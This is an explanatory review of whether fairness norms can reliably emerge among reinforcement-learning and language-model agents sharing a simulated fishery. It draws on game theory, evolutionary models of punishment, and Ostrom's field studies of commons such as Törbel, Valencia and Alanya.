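# Can fairness norms emerge reliably among learning agents that share a resource?

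## Shared resources, fairness norms and what "reliable" means

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off and shrinks when someone takes from it. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are the usual examples. Each user keeps everything they take, but the damage to the stock falls on everybody, so each has a reason to take more than the resource can sustain. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. The biologist Garrett Hardin expected ruin to be the normal result, while the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of communities that had avoided it.

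Communities that avoid depleting a shared resource often rely on norms. A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and back with approval or disapproval. A fairness norm governs how much each member may take or must contribute. Groups enforce many norms through sanctions, which are actions one agent takes to penalise another for its behaviour. Applying a sanction usually requires the punisher to give something up. This creates a further dilemma called second-order free-riding, where agents benefit from punishment but leave others to carry it out. Researchers have tried to get artificial learning agents to develop such norms, and the results depend a good deal on how one defines a norm and how one defines success.

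### A lake with five fishers

Many recent experiments use the same imaginary lake. It comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to test language models (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same arithmetic. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers privately decide how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses and no longer regrows.

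If each of the five fishers takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. The 50 tons they catch are the sustainable yield of a full lake, the most the group can take in one period without leaving less for the next. When the stock is *h* tons and the remaining fish double, the sustainable yield is half the stock, the largest catch *x* for which 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*.

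Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons a month while the others still take 10. The group catches 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. After they catch another 60 in the second month, the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month the fishers try to catch 60 tons from a lake that holds only 40, so no fish are left.

A fisher who takes the extra 10 tons reduces next month's stock by 20 tons, but loses only 4 tons if all five share that loss equally. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give the general rule from economic theory that users keep taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit. If all five fishers follow this rule and take 20 tons each, they empty the lake in the first month and miss the 120 tons each would have caught in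 a year of restraint.

A fisher who looks further ahead sees a bigger loss but cannot prevent it alone. A fisher who takes only 10 tons while the other four take 20 each gives up 10 tons now for a fifth of the 20 tons the lake will later hold, which is 4 tons. Overuse can therefore be an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

A fixed limit of ten tons per fisher does not solve the problem either. Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month, and everyone keeps to 10 after that. The stock at the start of each month is then 100, 80, 60 and 20 tons, and the fishers empty the lake in the fourth month. A norm that protects the lake must adjust the catch to the stock. At 80 tons, the sustainable equal share is 8 tons, and if each fisher accepts 6 for one month, the lake is full again.

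### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward it can expect, now and later, from taking action *a* in state *s*. Each time it tries the action, receives a reward *r* and lands in a new state *s*′, it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

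*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − η) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

η sets the size of the step, γ sets how much the future counts, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. On the lake, the state is the stock, the action is a catch and the reward is the tons landed. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, trained agents this way for a million steps with γ at 0.9, so a ton next month was worth nine-tenths of a ton this month. Bigger systems replace the table with a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

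In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards at the same time in a shared environment. This is harder than single-agent learning because each agent is part of the others' environment and all of them keep changing. A catch of 10 tons that earned a high reward while the others held back may earn a low one a thousand steps later. Designers also have to decide whether an agent learns from its own catch or the team's average. Chance also affects the outcome, and repeating a run with different seeds, or random starting points, shows how much.

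A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a text description of a situation and chooses what to do. In GovSim, each agent reads the rules of the lake and a list of its own memories, then says how much fish it will catch. A moderator then announces how much each agent caught, and the agents talk. Each agent writes down what it needs to remember, such as the community's agreement on a limit of 10 tons, and that note goes into its later prompts.

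The weights never change during any of this. Such an agent "learns" only by accumulating text during a run, and the next run starts without that text. This affects what it means for a norm to emerge. If trained agents with no other knowledge settle on 10 tons each, the pattern comes from their own history of rewards, but if language models do so, part of it may come from the human writing they were trained on, which includes plenty about fishing quotas and fair shares.

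### Measuring the outcome

An individual agent's reward is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of the whole. They used a video-game-like orchard where agents collect apples and can "tag" a rival with a beam that removes it from play for 25 steps. For *N* agents over *T* steps, with *R*ᵢ the total reward of agent *i*:

- Efficiency is the group's reward per step, Σ*R*ᵢ / *T*.
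- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σ*R*ᵢ). The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so equality is one minus the Gini.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A late average means that the resource lasted.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, and not tagged out, at any step.

Peace needs its own measure because the other measures can improve at its expense. In the orchard, sustainability recovered during training while peace declined, because agents that were out of the game could not pick apples.

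Piatti and colleagues adapted these measures for the lake. They express efficiency as a share of the best sustainable total (600 tons over 12 months) and count the months the lake survives. Their version has no tagging, so they do not score peace.

Take the lake with one greedy fisher. In the third month GovSim's rule hands out the last 40 tons one at a time, at random, among those still asking; call it 8 tons each. The greedy fisher ends with 48 tons and the others with 28, for a total of 160. Every pairing of the greedy fisher with another differs by 20 tons, and the formula counts each of the four pairings twice, which gives 160. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 160 yields a Gini of 0.10 and an equality of 0.90. The same sums for some other patterns of fishing give this:

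| Monthly catch | Months fished | Average month of catch | Total (tons) | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 10 | 12 | 6.5 | 600 | 100% | 1.00 |
| One takes 20, four take 10 | 3 | 2 | 160 | 27% | 0.90 |
| One takes 20, four take 7.5 | 12 | 6.5 | 600 | 100% | 0.80 |
| All take 20 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 17% | 1.00 |

The lake that collapsed in the third month has a higher equality score than the lake that survived because four fishers took less to accommodate the fifth. Equality scores also make outcomes look more equal than they are. With five agents, the lowest possible score is 0.20, when one agent takes everything, so a score of 0.80 is a quarter of the way from perfect equality to the minimum.

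### Preferences, norms and outcomes

A preference for equality built into an agent, a norm shared by a group, a sustainable outcome and an equal outcome are four different things, and each can occur without the other three. A healthy lake with equal catches is therefore not proof of a fairness norm.

The preference is usually inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's utility when others get more or less than it does. Simulations mostly borrow its form from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, with a parameter α for disadvantageous inequity aversion (dislike of having less than others) and β for advantageous inequity aversion (dislike of having more). A programmer can write this preference into the reward of only one agent. If the other four take whatever they like, in different amounts, no norm forms, catches are unequal and the lake is soon fished out. If all five have the preference,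 they may still end up in the last row of the table, because catches of 20 tons each are equal and so incur no penalty.

*Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is widespread but isn't a norm in this sense, because it doesn't depend on those beliefs. A norm can also persist after people stop doing what it prescribes. The entry cites a report on the Ik, whose starving hunters still had a norm of sharing prey but went out alone to avoid having to share.

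Work on learning agents tends to emphasise punishment. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) defines social norms as group behaviour patterns that rest on decentralised sanctioning. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) leaves sanctions out and separates knowing the rule from being motivated to obey it. Neither sanctions nor motivation guarantees a good result. A group could believe in and enforce a rule that the eldest fisher takes 30 tons and the rest 10, and its lake would be shared unequally and soon fished out.

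Bharadwaj and colleagues trained five agents on the team's average catch, which produced sustainability without equality. The lake lasted all 12 months and the agents landed 113 tons on average, but equality was 0.70, because a reward based on the total does not depend on how the catch is divided. With more random exploration in training, the lake also lasted the year, because each agent caught only about 2 tons in 12 months.

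Equality alone is even easier to achieve. In the GovSim fishery, agents running Llama-2-70B got a perfect equality score in every run and emptied the lake at the first harvest. They had not yet exchanged any messages, so they could not have formed a shared expectation.

Kant-Q, the method that Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, can produce equal catches without a fairness norm. Its agents update their tables only on steps where everyone happened to take the same action, so each learns which catch would be best if all took it. When the agents explored in lockstep from a common random seed, the lake survived, every agent caught 120 tons and equality was 1.00. When they explored separately, the lake lasted 5.4 months on average. These agents have no dislike of inequality and expect nothing of one another. If one of them started to overfish, the rest would neither notice nor punish it. The outcome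 measures are the same as they would be under a flawless fairness norm, and the difference shows only when an agent breaks the pattern.

### Five tests of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its definition of reliability for single AI agents from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent behaves the same way across runs, copes with changed conditions, fails predictably and does limited harm when it fails. The paper found that across 14 models, reliability improved only modestly over 18 months, while accuracy rose steadily.

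Their tests cover accidents but not deliberate attacks. Tests of a fairness norm must cover both, because a social dilemma rewards agents for exploiting others' restraint. The group that holds a norm also changes as members join and leave. Adapting reliability to both conditions gives five tests.

1. The norm appears in most repeated runs. Averages can hide a failure here: groups of the model Qwen-110B kept the fishery going for 6.6 months on average, but only two runs in five lasted the year. Results have improved since, and in one game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) groups of GPT-5 agents sustained the resource in five runs out of five. Five is a small number, though. A norm that fails 45% of the time would still pass five runs in a row about once in twenty attempts.

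2. It appears in different environments. GovSim includes a pasture with the same mathematics as the lake, grass and sheep in place of fish. GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake for 12 months in every run and the pasture for 2 months in every run. Whatever kept the fish alive, it was not a general grasp of fair shares.

3. It survives changes of membership. Newcomers have to find out what the rule is, and the group has to keep it up after the agents that started it have left. This is mostly a test of whether knowledge of the norm gets passed on.

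4. It survives agents that exploit it. Such an agent may know the rule perfectly well, so what counts is whether the others respond and whether anyone is willing to pay for the response. Kant-Q fails on its designers' own account, and they suggest adding a check on whether the other agents reason in the same way.

5. What it stabilises is good and fair. Norms can be more or less fair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes, and discriminatory ones can last a long time. A bad norm that passes the other four tests is worse than a fragile one, because it is harder to get rid of. Equal catches are also only one standard of fairness. They suit five identical fishers, and suit less well a group whose members differ in need or in the work they put in. Outsiders count as well: a price-fixing cartel is a norm of restraint with fair shares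 for its members, and its customers pay for it.

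## Predictions from game theory and evolutionary models

Game theory identifies which patterns of behaviour would last once a group had settled into them. Evolutionary models add a rule for how behaviour changes, usually that agents copy whoever is doing well. Economists and biologists developed both to explain people and animals. The results apply to artificial agents only to the extent that those agents respond to payoffs as the model assumes.

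### Selfish users who meet once

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, analyse a game that economists have used in laboratory experiments. Each of eight players simultaneously chooses how many units *x* to take from a common pool. A player's profit is 18*x* − 0.25*xX*, where *X* is the group's total, so each unit is worth less as the group takes more.

The group's profit peaks at a total of 36 units, or 4.5 each. At that point, a player who takes slightly more gains about 7.9 per extra unit, while the other seven lose about 7.9 combined. A selfish player ignores that loss and profits from taking more until everyone takes 8 units, a total of 64. By then the group's profit has fallen from 324 to 128.

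The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, prove that with diminishing returns and a fixed number of selfish users there is exactly one equilibrium, in which users overuse the resource but still make some profit. If anyone may join, newcomers keep arriving until no profit is left.

Letting the players punish one another changes nothing if they are all selfish and rational. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and comes too late to affect the harvest, so nobody does it. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat deters nobody. The same is true if the game is repeated a known number of times. Nobody punishes or limits their harvest in the last round, so restraint in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

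### Repetition and the folk theorem

If the game has no known end, however, keeping to a fair rule can be in each fisher's interest. Suppose each boat on the lake can land at most 20 tons a month, and a ton next month is worth γ tons now. Everyone takes 10 tons a month until somebody takes more, and from then on everyone tries to take 20. A fisher who keeps to the rule gets a total catch worth 10/(1 − γ) tons now. One who breaks it gets 20 tons now and 16 next month, when all five boats split the remaining 80 tons and empty the lake. Keeping to the rule is better when γ is above about 0.68. At 0.9, the value Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their agents, keeping to the rule is worth 100 tons and breaking it is worth about 34.

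Unfortunately, the same threat supports many other rules. At a γ of 0.9, it supports one in which one fisher takes 20 tons and the other four take 7.5 each, because each of the four would get 75 tons by complying and about 34 by rebelling. It also supports a rule that everyone takes 5 tons, which wastes half the sustainable yield. By the folk theorem, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if players care enough about the future and each averages at least as much as they would get if everyone defected forever, which is very little on a lake that collapses under defection.

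Repetition therefore makes a fairness norm possible, but no more likely than an unfair one. Sethi and Somanathan also object that the folk theorem allows groups to alternate between restraint and overuse indefinitely. Real communities that cooperate mostly continue to do so, and those that stop find it very hard to start again.

### What a dislike of inequality changes

Another approach drops the assumption that everyone is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, propose that a player *i* with payoff *x*ᵢ, in a group of *n*, has the utility

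*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The middle term is the cost of being behind others and the last term is the cost of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. In a pair, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 will give up a dollar to cut the other's payoff by $1.25. Laboratory experiments provide rough estimates of α and β in people. A designer can choose the values for artificial agents, and *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, by de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, surveys early attempts to do so.

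The last two months of fishing show how large β must be for restraint to be worthwhile. The lake is full at the start of the first month, and the five fishers split the remaining stock equally in the second, so their only real decision is how much to take in the first. Once each has taken 10 tons, an extra ton taken that month removes two tons from the final stock. The taker's share of that loss is 0.4 tons, which leaves a net gain of 0.6 tons. The other fishers each lose 0.4 tons, so the taker ends up one ton ahead of each of them, which lowers the taker's utility by β. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if β is at least 0.6.

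That calculation assumes that the other four hold back. These are a fisher's total catches over the two months, for two levels of catch in the first:

| The other four each take | Fisher takes 10 | Fisher takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 30 tons, level with the others | 36 tons, 10 ahead |
| 20 tons | 14 tons, 10 behind | 20 tons, level with the others |

In the top row, a fisher with a β of 0.7 values the 36 tons at 29 and prefers to take 10. In the bottom row, the same fisher takes 20, because holding back would mean a smaller catch and falling behind. A strong dislike of falling behind makes holding back even less attractive. With an α of 1, the 14 tons are worth only 4. Inequity aversion therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. If all the fishers have a β above 0.6, shared restraint and shared overfishing are both equilibria. Falk and colleagues see this as the reason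 talking helps. Promises have no effect between selfish players, but they can help fair-minded players settle on the better equilibrium.

One fisher with a β below 0.6 is enough to prevent cooperation. That fisher takes 20 tons whatever the rest do. If any of the other four takes an extra ton, they gain a net 0.6 tons, move ahead of the three restrained fishers and come closer to the greedy one. They hold back only if 3β is greater than 2.4 + α. Since α is at least as large as β, this would need a β above 1.2, which the model excludes. Fehr and Schmidt prove more generally that if a large enough share of players have a low β, the only equilibrium is zero cooperation. The threshold for β also rises with group size. If the stock still doubles, the threshold for *n* fishers is 1 − 2/*n*, so ten fishers would each need a β of at least 0.8.

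In the eight-player game, where returns diminish, a higher β lets the group sustain a lower total. If all eight players have a β of 0.6 and an α of 4, every equal split of a total between about 55 and 70 units is an equilibrium. An equal split of the best total, 36, is an equilibrium only if every player has a β of at least 0.875. The range extends above the selfish total of 64 because players who hate being behind will match others' overuse even at a loss to themselves. Falk and colleagues show that the least fair-minded player sets the limit for the whole group, and that a single egoist rules out any equal split that improves on 64. If a quarter of people are selfish, only about 10% of randomly drawn groups of eight have no egoist. Unequal equilibria with less overuse are possible with some egoists, but only if at least five of the eight players are fair-minded and those players mind being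 ahead a lot and being behind rather little. Falk and colleagues doubt that many people are like that.

### When a threat to punish is credible

Fehr and Schmidt then add a second stage, in which every player sees what the others did and can pay *c* to take one unit away from any of them. A player who hates having less than others may now punish them just to close the gap, even with no hope of future gain.

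Take a lone enforcer on the lake, with four selfish fishers. Removing a ton from an offender costs the enforcer *c* tons and narrows the gap between them by 1 − *c*. It also leaves the enforcer *c* tons further behind the three fishers who kept to the rule and punished nobody. Putting these together, punishment is worth it when *c* is less than α/[4(1 + α)]. However large α is, it must cost less than a quarter of a ton to remove a ton. For a group with *n*′ enforcers the condition is

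*c* < αᵢ / [(*n* − 1)(1 + αᵢ) − (*n*′ − 1)(αᵢ + βᵢ)]

and it has to hold for every enforcer. On the lake each enforcer also needs a β of at least 0.6, or they would overfish themselves. Company makes punishing easier, since an enforcer who leaves the work to the others ends up ahead of them and dislikes that too. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, the highest tolerable cost rises from 0.125 tons for one enforcer to 0.31 for four.

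Suppose *c* is 0.1, and one selfish fisher takes 20 tons instead of 10. Without punishment, the offender would end the two months with 36 tons and everyone else with 26. The enforcer gives up 1.1 tons to remove 11.1 from the offender, which leaves both with 24.9. The offender would have had 30 by sticking to the rule, so the threat is enough to deter him and the enforcer never has to carry it out. A single fair-minded fisher can therefore hold four selfish ones to the rule, whereas a single selfish fisher could wreck the arrangement among four fair-minded ones if there were no punishment.

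The threat enforces a limit of 15 tons each just as well, and that limit damages the lake. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on the best equilibrium because it stands out as equal and efficient. That seems reasonable for people who can survey the whole game, but the best equilibrium would not stand out to a learning agent that knows only the rewards it has received so far.

### Who pays for punishment

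Fehr and Schmidt take the enforcers' preferences as given. Evolutionary models have to explain how enforcers survive second-order free-riding, in which agents cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) address this problem. If agents copy whoever does best, enforcers become scarce, and defection then becomes advantageous again.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the evolution of norms in his 1986 paper *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. *Axelrod's metanorms models* describes a population of 20 players, each with two traits on a scale from 0 to 7, which gives 64 possible strategies. Boldness is the willingness to defect at the risk of being seen, and vengefulness is the readiness to punish a defection one has seen. More successful players leave more offspring in the next generation. Vengeful players first drive boldness down. Once few defections are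 left, vengeful players gain nothing from the trait and occasionally lower their own scores by punishing, so vengefulness can fade and boldness can return.

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, a rule that players also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. Players who punish defectors then avoid punishment themselves, and in Axelrod's runs the norm held. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, rebuilt the model and also found that runs settled on high vengefulness faster and more predictably with metanorms. But the result is fragile. Other re-implementations produced the opposite outcome when researchers ran the model for longer, changed some parameters slightly or replaced arbitrary assumptions with others. Axelrod had stopped after 100 generations, and a norm that looks established by then may still collapse later.

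Punishing non-punishers can also sustain a rule regardless of its content, as *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows. If the fishers' rule is to burn one ton of fish on the beach each month, and they fine three tons from anyone who doesn't burn it or doesn't join in the fining, each fisher does better by burning the fish. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which norms that lower both the individual's payoff and the group's can be stable. This is perhaps the theory's most important result for the question of fairness, because it means that strong enforcement is no evidence that a norm is fair, or even useful.

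Metanorms also raise the question of who punishes those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Theorists have proposed several ways out:

- An institution, such as a paid guard, can do the punishing. Someone then has to set it up and fund it, and everyone would rather leave that to others too.
- Punishment may cost next to nothing. This is plausible for a disapproving remark and much less so for a fight over fishing gear.
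- Agents may tend to copy the majority. Henrich and Boyd's argument is that in a cooperative group there are few defectors to punish and even fewer non-punishers, so the cost of punishing shrinks at each higher level. A weak pull towards the common behaviour can then outweigh it.
- Punishers can wait for company. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which punishing pays once enough members of the group take part. A lone punisher would lose out.
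- Punishers may gain directly if their targets change their ways. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, let punished free-riders start cooperating and let punishers act only some of the time. In their simulations modest punishment was then enough to produce a lot of cooperation.

Krasnow and colleagues' answer seems most relevant to reinforcement learning, because agents that learn from reward can change their behaviour after a penalty. But it only works if the punisher stays around long enough, and receives enough of the benefit, to recover what it lost by punishing.

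### Norms on a changing resource

Sethi and Somanathan's model has no metanorms. Its population has three types: defectors who harvest a lot, cooperators who harvest little, and enforcers who harvest little and sanction every defector. A type's share of the population grows when that type earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, a rule known as replicator dynamics. Universal defection is always stable, because a few enforcers can't hurt defectors much and lose heavily by sanctioning so many of them. A mixture of cooperators and enforcers can also be stable if there are enough enforcers to make defection unprofitable.

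Suppose there are 50 fishers, overfishing brings a fisher an extra 10 tons, and each sanction takes half a ton from its target. It then takes 20 enforcers, or 40% of the population, to cancel the gain. If the gain doubles, because the price of fish rises or someone brings in better nets, it takes 40. If the gain rises above 25 tons, even 50 enforcers are not enough, and restraint is no longer stable. The enforcers' own losses from sanctioning don't change these thresholds, because they have nobody to sanction in a group without defectors, but those losses do affect how large an outbreak of defection the group can recover from.

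This model explains how a norm can persist, which the folk theorem leaves open. A norm can appear stable while conditions slowly worsen, then collapse quickly once there are too few enforcers. If the price of fish later falls back, the norm doesn't return, because universal defection is also stable at the old price. The norm is vulnerable because enforcers earn exactly what cooperators earn when no one defects, so selection doesn't maintain their numbers. If defectors keep reappearing, punishing them lowers enforcers' earnings, and enforcers gradually decline until the norm fails. Sethi and Somanathan found, however, that restraint can survive under some parameter values if all three types keep reappearing at random.

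In this model, the stock also responds to the harvest. Whenever some of the resource would survive universal defection, there is a cooperative equilibrium with a larger stock. If the norm collapses, the stock falls, in some cases to extinction. The model's assumptions also imply that a recovering stock makes cheating more profitable, because each hour of fishing brings in more when fish are plentiful. Sanctions that were strong enough when the fishery was depleted may therefore be too weak once the fish come back.

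In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) also model a resource that responds to behaviour. They study how to divide what shared pools produce among the people who can contribute to them. The model has 50 individuals on a network, each with about four neighbours and a local pool centred on them. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, the contributions grow by up to half, and each pool's members receive the proceeds. Everyone also consumes resources at each step, and anyone who becomes too poor can no longer contribute. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who earned more.

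When each pool divided its proceeds equally, cooperation and wealth both fell to nearly zero, because defectors got the same share as cooperators without contributing. Dividing the proceeds by contribution kept cooperation at about 0.5, but the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. Defectors received nothing, so they fell below the minimum needed to contribute and could never contribute again, even if they copied a cooperating neighbour.

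Oin and colleagues then trained a central planner by reinforcement learning to divide each pool. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the planner raised cooperation close to 1 and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. Its reward was the average level of resources, with no term for equality, so the lower inequality was a by-product. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, its policy came close to a simple formula. The planner divided most pools almost entirely by contribution, but in the poorest ones it split about 40% equally, which kept members from dropping out for good.

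Training the planner failed in all eight runs without guidance, but succeeded in seven of eight when the planner began by imitating hand-written rules. It did worse on new networks and over much longer runs, and on two of the four kinds of network, cooperation eventually declined and inequality rose sharply. A simpler rule that Oin and colleagues extracted from the planner's behaviour, which also takes account of how well connected each pool is, remained effective on all four. The planner's division is not a norm in the sense used here, because it is imposed from outside and the individuals expect nothing of one another. But the results suggest that dividing the resource strictly by contribution is not a safe alternative to equal shares, because it can push out people whom the group needs.

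### From equilibria to agents that learn

An equilibrium is a point where learning could settle. If nobody responds to overfishing, selfish agents that keep trying alternatives should eventually drift away from restraint, because each agent gains by taking more. Theory can therefore rule out a norm of restraint that nobody enforces with some confidence, as long as the agents learn by seeking individual gains. Kant-Q agents don't, so they can stay at a point that is not an equilibrium for selfish players.

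The models are much less informative about which equilibrium the agents will reach. Replicator dynamics can model some forms of individual learning, but it assumes that successful behaviour spreads through the population, whereas a Q-learner learns only from its own rewards. To discover that punishing is worthwhile, a Q-learner has to punish several times at a loss, while its targets are still learning what the penalty is for, and then connect a better catch much later with those punishments. The folk theorem doesn't explain how agents would learn this, since it shows that a threat would deter players who already understand it.

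Random exploration keeps reintroducing defectors, which gradually weakens enforcement, but it also reintroduces enforcers. The outcome also depends on the starting mix. If the 50 fishers begin as equal thirds of defectors, cooperators and enforcers, each defector gains 10 tons and loses about 8 to punishment by the roughly 17 enforcers, so defection spreads. If 25 of them begin as enforcers, defectors lose more than they gain and die out, provided enforcers lose little enough by punishing that they don't dwindle first.

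## Field studies of communities that share a resource

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asks readers to picture a pasture open to everyone, where each herder keeps as many cattle as possible. This may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease hold down the numbers of people and animals. Once the land can support no more cattle, each herder still gains by adding another, and together they ruin the pasture. The essay's main subject was population growth, for which Hardin saw no technical solution. According to the website Power Explained, he later narrowed the claim to an "unmanaged" commons and accepted that a managed one might work or fail.

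Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, objected that people can often change the rules they live under. In one of her models, two herders can hire an enforcer if both accept the terms. Each would veto an unequal deal, so they split both the grazing and the fee equally, as long as the fee is smaller than the gain. Her main evidence, though, was other researchers' fieldwork in communities that had shared a resource, some for centuries.

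### Pastures, canals and fishing grounds

Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. In 1483 its residents formed an association to regulate the summer pastures, forests and wasteland they owned in common. A rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed over the winter. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the quota, and kept half the money. Cheating was hard to hide, because the villagers counted the cows at the start of the season to work out each family's share of the cheese. Families that sent more cows usually owed more work on paths and barns.

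Families with more hay could send more cows, so these shares were proportional rather than equal. The timber shares were closer to equal. A forester marked the trees, and teams from the eligible households felled them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then drew lots for the stacks, so nobody had a reason to make one bigger than the rest.

Around Valencia in Spain, farmers take irrigation water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he may take all that his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. The next farmer in line usually stands nearby and has good reason to watch him. Paid ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They answer to a chief official, the syndic, whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals meet outside the cathedral as a court, without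 lawyers, and rule on disputes immediately. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water go first.

The books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive from the similar irrigation system at Castellón. They record 441 fines in one year and 499 in the other. Guards brought about two-thirds of the charges and farmers the rest. Around 200 offences a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3%. Still, there was one recorded theft a year for every five irrigators. The fines were a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the offenders appear only once in a year's book.

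About 100 fishers at Alanya in Turkey divided up fishing spots instead of fish. In the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots, and members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a remedy. Each September the fishers listed every usable site, spaced so that one net didn't block another, and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day until May, so everyone got the good spots equally often. Anyone who took another boat's good spot would meet its rightful user there that morning. The fishers easily settled the few breaches in the coffeehouse.

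The village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka had an equally careful rotation, but it did not protect the fishery's profits. About 300 fishers lived there, many of them using half-mile-long nets that they hauled in from the beach. The beach had room for two nets at a time and could keep 20 to 30 in regular use. Each net had eight shares, and the nets took turns in a fixed sequence that spread the valuable dawn hauls among them. But every family gained by adding a net. With 20 nets, one share earned 1/160 of the catch. Two sons who inherited that share jointly would get 1/320 each, but if one of them took a share in a new net instead, they would get 1/168 each.

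The number of nets rose from 32 in 1933 to 71 in 1945 and 108 in 1966. A national law had capped it at the 1933 level, but officials didn't enforce the cap, and politicians helped local supporters register more nets. The other fishers once managed to shut out 24 new nets by restarting the sequence just before the new nets' turn came. When they tried again, a brawl broke out at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were included.

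By 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year. Paul Alexander, who spent two years in the village, never saw a dispute over whose turn it was. The rotation was fair and the fishers kept to it, but they had no effective limit on the number of nets. Equal turns also stopped producing equal incomes. An owner of one share now got a turn in the season of big catches only about one year in three, and poorer owners began selling their shares to people who could afford shares in several nets.

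Fishers in Bodrum, west of Alanya, never established a rotation. The Turkish government encouraged some of them to buy trawlers and rarely enforced the three-mile limit meant to keep trawlers away from the small boats. Six groups with different equipment competed for the same fish. The total catch stayed about the same while the catch for a given effort fell sharply, and a cooperative that tried to mediate had disappeared by 1983. Any limit would have hurt some groups more than others, which made it hard to find a rule that all of them would accept as fair.

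### Eight design principles

Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common and found none. She proposed eight broader principles instead, and called the list "quite speculative".

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members leave, and the members have less reason to leave anything.
2. Rules that fit local conditions and contributions. Limits suit the way the resource behaves, and people who receive more also put in more. In a later version of the list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the name of this principle is "Proportional Equivalence between Benefits and Costs".
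3. A say in the rules. Most people who live under a rule can help to change it. They know the resource at first hand and can adjust the rule when conditions change.
4. Monitoring by the users, or by people who answer to them. Users who can see that others comply needn't fear that they are the only ones holding back, and they can dismiss a lazy guard.
5. Graduated sanctions. A first offence costs little, which reminds offenders that someone is watching without turning them against the group. Repeated or serious offences cost more.
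6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. If each household owes a day's work on the canal, someone has to decide whether sending a child counts. If it does, families that sent a strong adult will soon send children too.
7. Freedom to organise. Outside governments accept the users' right to make rules. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a rule can ask an official to overturn it, as happened in Mawelle.
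8. Nesting, for larger systems. Farmers on one ditch can manage their own turns, but they need a larger body to look after the dam that supplies everyone.

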